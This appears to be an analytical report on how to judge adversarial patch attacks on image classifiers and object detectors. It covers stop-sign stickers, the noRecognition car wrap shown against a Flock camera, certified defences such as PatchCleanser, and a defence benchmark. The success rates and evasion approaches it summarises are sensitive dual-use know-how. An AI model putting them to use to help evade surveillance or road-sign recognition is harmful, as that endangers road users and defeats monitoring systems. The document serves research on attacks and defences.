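*Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) recommends comparing attacks that make faint changes to images by how visible they are when they succeed equally often, or by how often they succeed when they are equally hard to see. If attacks are matched only by pixel limit, a weak one can look stealthier than a strong one simply because it does less. In one case, the paper's method made an attack clearly less visible while lowering its success rate of about 96% by 0.44 percentage points. The paper reports both quantities, so readers can judge whether the trade-off is worthwhile.

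A weighted average hides such choices and can also miss useful compromises. With equal weights, patches A and B both average 50, while patch C averages 45 because it scores 45 on each measure. Any other weights raise either A or B above 50 and leave C at 45. C therefore never ranks first, even though it is the only one of the three that meets a requirement of at least 40% on both measures.

Wei, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Adversarial Attack Meets Computer Vision*, propose a combined index of this kind, called hiPAA:

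0.3 × effectiveness + 0.2 × robustness + 0.2 × stealthiness + 0.1 × aesthetics + 0.1 × practicability + 0.1 × economics

Effectiveness is the proportion of the model's accuracy that the attack removes. Thirty people rated stealthiness, aesthetics and practicability. Attacks that cost less to produce score higher for economics.

The patch by Brown and colleagues and a sticker for the camera lens both score 0.66, although they have little in common. The patch scores 1.00 for effectiveness and 0.24 for stealthiness, while the lens sticker scores 0.49 and 0.88. Changing the three largest weights, with the other three left at 0.1, breaks the tie in either direction:

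| Weights for effectiveness, robustness and stealthiness | Patch by Brown and colleagues | Lens sticker |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 (published) | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.59 | 0.70 |

The published weights also give appearance more influence than they seem to. Each attack received almost the same rating for aesthetics as for stealthiness, so the two criteria effectively act as a single appearance score with a weight of 0.3, the same as effectiveness. Both attacks score 0.99 for economics, so that criterion doesn't affect the difference between their overall scores.

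The index also leaves out patch size. According to Karmon and colleagues, the patch by Brown and colleagues succeeds about 90% of the time when it covers 10% of the image, so an effectiveness of 1.00 presumably refers to a larger patch or a single demonstration. If the viewers rated a picture of a smaller patch, the index combines one patch's effectiveness with another's appearance.

Wei and colleagues suggest letting users set their own weights, since fixed weights won't suit every situation. They also advise caution with the effectiveness scores, which come from studies that used different tests. But new weights wouldn't fix the robustness score, which counts how many of six factors a study considered: other models, lighting, background, distance, angle and rotation. An attack tested under all six would score 1.00 for robustness even if it failed under five.

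## What a result under one standard says about the other

A patch's digital success is not enough to show that it is dangerous on the road, or a failed printout to prove safety. People often draw these conclusions from studies that did not test them. Both require further premises, and experiments have tested several of these.

### "It works on the unaltered image, so it is a real-world threat"

An unaltered-image test can establish that a model fails on one exact file. For that failure to threaten anyone on a street, three more things have to be true:

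1. The failure survives printing, distance, angle, light and the camera.
2. Failures in single frames add up to a wrong decision by the whole system.
3. Someone could put the patch in place and would gain more from it than from a simpler trick.

The physical evidence contradicts the premise that an attack that works in an unaltered image will survive transformations. Even a tiny digital change can end an attack. *Robust adversarial inputs* (Athalye, 2017) shows a picture of a cat that the classifier Inception v3 labeled a desktop computer. Enlarging the picture by a factor of 1.002 brought back the label "tabby cat". That adds about 0.6 of a pixel to the width of a 299-pixel-wide image.

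Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, found the same weakness in attacks on an object detector. They altered ten images individually, and Faster R-CNN missed the object in all of them. When they halved the images' resolution and enlarged them back to their original size, the detector found all ten objects.

The team then made three patterns, each covering a whole stop sign, that had to work across many video frames. They digitally pasted each pattern into the video and adjusted it to the sign's shape and brightness in every frame. They also printed the patterns, stuck them to a real stop sign and filmed it while driving past, with an ordinary stop sign nearby as a control. The table shows how often Faster R-CNN missed each sign.

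| Pattern | Pasted in by computer | Printed | Ordinary sign nearby | Attack gain in print |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 99% | 35% | 42% | −7 points |
| Second | 91% | 57% | 52% | 6 points |
| Third, the most extreme | 98% | 63% | 26% | 36 points |

All three patterns worked almost perfectly in the digital test, which was already harder than a test on one unaltered image, but only the third had a clear effect in print. The true gains are probably somewhat higher, because the ordinary sign was smaller than the attacked one (20 inches versus 30) and therefore harder to detect.

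The assumption about the whole system can also fail. In simulations by Wang, Luo and colleagues, the cars stopped at every sign despite the patches. The inference is safe only when the attacker can deliver the image file to the model unchanged.

### "Printed attacks failed, so there is no threat"

In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) argued that there was little to fear from adversarial examples because printed ones had failed to fool a detector. A few months later, the same researchers succeeded in fooling one. For the earlier paper, they altered 100 photographs of stop signs with three standard methods, which spread changes over the whole sign. They printed the signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, roughly like seeing a full-size sign from 2 and 5 metres. The table shows how often the detector YOLO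 found the printed signs.

| Printed sign | From 0.5 m | From 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Not attacked | 65% | 28% |
| Fast sign method (one large step) | 57% | 29% |
| Iterative method (many small steps) | 29% | 27% |
| L-BFGS method (search for a small change) | 34% | 33% |

The iterative method cut detection by more than half from close up, but by only one point from 1.5 metres. YOLO detected only 28% of the clean printouts at that distance, so no attack could have lowered detection by more than 28 points. That limit does not explain the failure, because YOLO also detected the attacked versions of about 24 of those 28 signs.

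The group also drove a car towards larger printouts attached to a real stop sign. They describe only one misreading, in which YOLO reported a sports ball for two frames. They argued that a car could ignore such brief errors by taking a majority vote over recent frames.

The title of Lu and colleagues' paper claims more than their argument supports. Their experiment is good evidence that patterns made for one view fail in others, but it leaves open whether anyone could make a pattern that works from most distances and angles. All three of their methods search for a pattern that works in a single image. They also concede that their attack on the detector may have been relatively weak.

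Critics replied within days. Ian Goodfellow, a Google researcher, told Quartz that the patterns "do clearly interfere" with the detector, and the results from half a metre support him. Athalye published the cat picture five days after the paper, along with a second version that kept its wrong label under random rotations, shifts and changes of size. The second version settled the open question for a classifier, but not for a detector. David Forsyth, who co-wrote the original paper, told Quartz that the correct conclusion was "more research is needed".

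Athalye and colleagues later applied the method to solid objects. They took 100 photographs of a 3D-printed turtle from many viewpoints, and the classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 of them and a turtle in two. It recognised an unaltered copy every time. The result showed that a printed attack can survive large changes of view, although the pattern covered the turtle's whole surface and so was not a patch in the usual sense.

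Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and tested a small road-sign classifier they had trained. In the lab, the classifier labelled the sign as a 45 mph speed limit at all 15 combinations of distance and angle. From a moving car, it did so in 84.8% of the sampled frames. It recognised the sign without stickers in every frame.

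However, the researchers had cropped each picture to the sign by hand. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) objected that close cropping removes much of the effect of distance and angle. A detector has to find the sign itself, and its boxes rarely fit exactly, so the pattern's position within the box varies. Lu and colleagues ran YOLO and Faster R-CNN on the attackers' own video, and both detected the attacked signs about as well as ordinary ones. They gave no frame counts because they considered the effect too strong to need significance tests.

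Eykholt and colleagues also tried looser, partly random crops. On the same classifier, the stickers still suppressed the stop sign in 90% of cases on average, but the share read as the chosen speed limit fell to 70%. Hand cropping therefore explains only part of the stickers' success. The detector test was also limited, because the attackers had designed the stickers for small classifiers. It showed that the stickers didn't transfer to two detectors, but not whether stickers made for a detector would work. Lu and colleagues say that they do not claim detectors are immune.

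By December 2017, both groups had fooled a detector with printed patterns. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers*, reported that YOLO v2 saw their stickered sign only when the camera was close. Lu and colleagues succeeded with patterns over the whole sign but found that patterns confined to a small part of it rarely worked. Eykholt and colleagues gave full counts for outdoor film in 2018:

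| Detector | Two stickers | Poster over the whole sign |
|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 (used to make the patterns) | missed in 146 of 230 frames (63.5%) | missed in 156 of 215 frames (72.5%) |
| Faster R-CNN | missed in 47 of 249 frames (18.9%) | missed in 84 of 209 frames (40.2%) |

A majority vote would not have helped YOLO v2, because it missed the sign in most frames. But filming began only 30 feet (about 9 metres) from the sign, while Wang, Luo and colleagues' simulated car needed about 15 metres to brake from 30 mph. At that speed, a car would have to detect the sign before the point where filming began. Eykholt and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only the detector and that the effect on a full control system is unknown. A Robohub post about the stickers is less careful and infers a possible crash directly from missed frames.

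The July printouts failed, but that does not show that patches pose no threat, because nobody had yet tried a pattern designed for that detector and to work from many views. A failed physical test is stronger evidence of safety when the attackers designed the patch for the tested model and conditions and searched hard for a good one. Even then, it does not show that the detector is safe from someone who can upload a file.

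There is also a reason to worry less about patches even if they work. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) points out that putting a bag over a stop sign or knocking it down takes much less skill than making an adversarial pattern. Self-driving cars have to cope with missing signs anyway, because some blow over in the wind. This is a good reason not to treat stop-sign attacks as a new kind of danger, but it applies less well when the attacker wants people to keep reading the sign. *ShapeShifter* (2018), which describes another stop-sign attack, predicts that people would probably notice its patterns but still read the sign correctly, so the sign might stay up longer than one with a bag over it.

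### "A model that resists every unaltered-image patch resists printed ones"

Under the right conditions, this inference is valid. Take an image x and a region in which the attacker may choose any pixel values, and suppose the model gives the right answer for every possible pattern there. Someone then prints one of these patterns, p, and the printer, light and camera together turn it into t(p). If nothing outside the region changes, the camera's picture is

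(1 − m)·x + m·t(p)

This is the formula for a patched image, with t(p) in place of p. Since t(p) is one of the allowed patterns, the model already gives the right answer for it.

In the four-pixel strip from earlier, suppose the attacker may change only the last two pixels and sets them to 0.0 and 1.0. Printing and photographing might turn these values into 0.2 and 0.8, so the model receives 0.9, 0.8, 0.2, 0.8. This picture still differs from the original only in the last two pixels, so it is in the set that the model is known to resist. If blur also darkens the second pixel to 0.7, the picture is no longer in that set.

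A patch can also become too large for the region. When a camera halves its distance from a patch, the patch covers four times as much of the picture, so one that covered 2% now covers 8%. Rotation can also make a patch extend beyond the region, because a square turned by 45 degrees needs an upright square with twice its area to contain it.

Some changes happen outside the patch. A white patch may cause a camera with automatic exposure to darken the whole picture, and JPEG compression can alter any pixel that shares a block with the patch. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes an attacker who puts a dotted sticker on the camera without touching the object.

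The premise that a model resists every patch is usually the weakest point, because nobody can test every pattern. A colour patch of 32 by 32 pixels has 256 to the power of 3,072 possible versions. In practice, "resists every patch" usually means only that the researchers searched and found no patch that worked.

### How a certificate covers every pattern

A certified defence closes this gap with a proof. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, cover parts of the image with masks, using a set in which at least one mask hides the whole patch wherever it is. Their defence works with any image classifier and has three steps:

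1. Run the classifier with each mask in turn. If all the predictions agree, return that label.
2. If they disagree, take each prediction that differs from the majority, keep its mask in place and add every mask in the set as a second one. If all of these two-mask predictions match the original minority prediction, return that label.
3. If no minority prediction passes, return the majority label.

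Suppose a classifier labels a clean photograph "banana" under every mask and every pair of masks. An attacker then adds a patch that changes the label to "toaster". One of the masks covers the patch completely, and under that mask the label is still "banana", so the masked predictions can't all be "toaster".

If "toaster" is a minority prediction, the second round pairs the mask that produced it with the mask that hides the patch. That pair gives "banana", so the defence rejects "toaster". If "banana" is a minority prediction, the mask that hides the patch gives "banana" with every second mask, so the defence returns "banana". If "banana" is the majority prediction, the defence rejects every wrong minority prediction and returns "banana".

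The argument doesn't depend on the patch's pixel values, so it covers every pattern of the permitted size, including patterns designed by someone who knows the defence. It also replaces an impossible number of tests with a manageable number. With 36 masks, for example, checking a photograph takes 666 runs of the classifier, 36 with one mask and 630 with two.

On ImageNet, the defence labelled 83.9% of clean photographs correctly. It certified 62.1% of all the photographs against one square patch covering 2% of the image at any position. The other 37.9% lack this proof, either because the classifier mislabelled the clean photograph or because some of the masks changed its answer, but they are not necessarily vulnerable.

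Each certificate applies to one photograph. If the camera moves, a cloud passes or a van drives into view, the clean image changes, and the classifier might fail under a pair of masks that caused no error before, so the whole check has to be run again. A certificate for the view of a sign from 20 metres doesn't cover the view from 10 metres, where the patch also takes up four times the area in the image.

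That check is rarely possible on a real street because it needs the correct label and a picture without the patch. Xiang and colleagues therefore treat the 62.1% as an estimate of how robust the defence would be in use, and do not promise a correct answer for any particular new image. The defender also has to estimate the largest patch an attacker might use, and the guarantee no longer holds if that estimate is too small.

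### Eleven defences in one benchmark

Most defences offer no proof of robustness. In August 2025, Zheng and colleagues compared nine such defences with two certified ones, all meant to protect object detectors. They made 94 kinds of patch with 13 attack methods and digitally pasted them into photographs to produce 94,000 images.

Under attack and without a defence, the detectors' AP for people averaged 30.74%. The three best defences, NutNet, PAD and NAPGuard, each raised the average to about 76%. Their lowest results across the detectors and attacks were 56%, 41% and 47% respectively, so a defence with a good average could still have a serious weakness. NAPGuard was the best at locating patches, but the attack success rate was lowest with NutNet, which suggests that finding the patch and restoring recognition need to be scored separately.

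The benchmark also reports that defences did little against natural-looking patches. Two such attacks left AP at 71% and 73% with no defence, compared with 34% to 44% for three other attacks, so the defences had much less lost AP to recover.

The attackers had made these patches to fool the detectors, without accounting for the defences. When Zheng and colleagues designed new patches against each defence, several of the defences failed. SAC, which tries to find and remove the patch, was easy to bypass, while PAD held up relatively well. A high score on a fixed set of images therefore can't show that a defence would withstand the strongest patch.

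For the certified defences, the team limited the number and size of the patches. Against one single-patch attack on YOLOv3, NutNet did better than the certified defence ObjectSeeker, with an AP of 87.42% compared with 69.16%, but only ObjectSeeker has a guarantee that covers patterns nobody has tried.

The physical test was much smaller. Zheng and colleagues took 540 photographs of 30 patches, or 18 per patch, from 3, 6 and 9 metres, under five levels of light and at angles of up to 90 degrees either way. Distance and light alone give 15 combinations, which left almost no room to test each patch at several angles.

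Even so, the defences ranked differently in front of a camera. PAD came second in the digital test but fell behind many others in the camera test, because it mistook people for patches and removed them. The patches also became less effective at greater distances. The team left patches printed on clothes and cars to future work, and a much-publicised project used those surfaces a year later.

### The noRecognition project

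Bill Swearingen, a security professional from Kansas City, makes patterns for clothing and cars that are meant to stop software from detecting whatever they cover. News reports about the project, called noRecognition, describe many computer tests and one public drive past a camera.

Assodigitale's *A Def Con un pattern inganna le telecamere Flock* reports the results of the computer tests. The project's dashboard lists 31.7 million trials against eleven targets. The project simulated the printing and the camera and had full access to the models. Against a detector from an installed camera, the best reported result was 148 missed detections in 240 cases, or 61.7%. The figure for YOLOv5 was 90%.

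In this report's terms, these are results from transformation tests. With 240 cases, the 61.7% figure has a margin of error of about six percentage points. If Swearingen chose the pattern by its score on those same cases, the figure is probably also too high, because the best score among millions of trials is partly due to luck. Testing the pattern on new cases would correct for that, and running the original cases without the pattern would show the attack gain.

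According to TechSpot, Swearingen says the project has produced patterns that can defeat all eleven algorithms, but Assodigitale reports that it has not shown one pattern that works against all of them. Both statements can be true if different patterns defeat different algorithms. In that case, some of the eleven would still detect a person wearing a shirt printed with one pattern.

The drive took place on 7 August 2026 at Def Con, a security conference in Las Vegas. A Toyota Yaris covered in the pattern passed a camera made by Flock, whose cameras record vehicles for police and local communities. The project says that the camera recorded the car but sent no alert. Centrum.cz's *Vzor vytištěný na fólii ošálí AI v dopravních kamerách* reports a stronger result, that the system did not detect a vehicle at all. The criteria differ because a camera can detect a car without sending an alert. The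 camera's logs would show which criterion the drive met, but according to Centrum.cz, the project has released neither the raw logs nor the full video, and no independent audit is available.

Caradisiac's *Ce hacker a trouvé comment rendre une Toyota Yaris presque invisible* calls the demonstration promising but limited to a single public trial. A pattern that works on only one pass in five could still succeed in a single trial. The test would also need several passes with the bare Yaris to show that the camera normally reacts to that car in that place.

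Neither kind of evidence can replace the other. The 61.7% score doesn't measure a wrapped car's chance of escaping a Flock camera, partly because Assodigitale lists the detector used for that score separately from Flock's plate readers. The drive can't confirm a rate measured over 240 simulated cases. A certificate for patches covering 2% of an image may not apply to a wrapped car, which can fill much of the frame.

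### Matching the test to the claim

| Claim | Suitable test |
|---|---|
| This model has a weakness | An unaltered-image test with valid pixel values and a stated patch budget. One success is enough. |
| This uploaded file will get past a filter | The saved file, put through the same resizing, cropping and compression that the service uses. |
| This printed object hides something from a camera | A physical test over stated distances, angles and lighting, with the bare object and a plain patch as controls. |
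| This defence works | A certificate for stated patch sizes, or attacks by people who know the defence. A claim about printed patches also needs a physical test. |

Simulated transformations help testers choose which patches to print and find out which changes weaken them. For a patch in an uploaded file, these tests can be enough to establish whether it works, because a tester can copy the service's processing exactly. Nobody can simulate the conditions on a street exactly, so a claim about a printed object still has to be tested with a camera.
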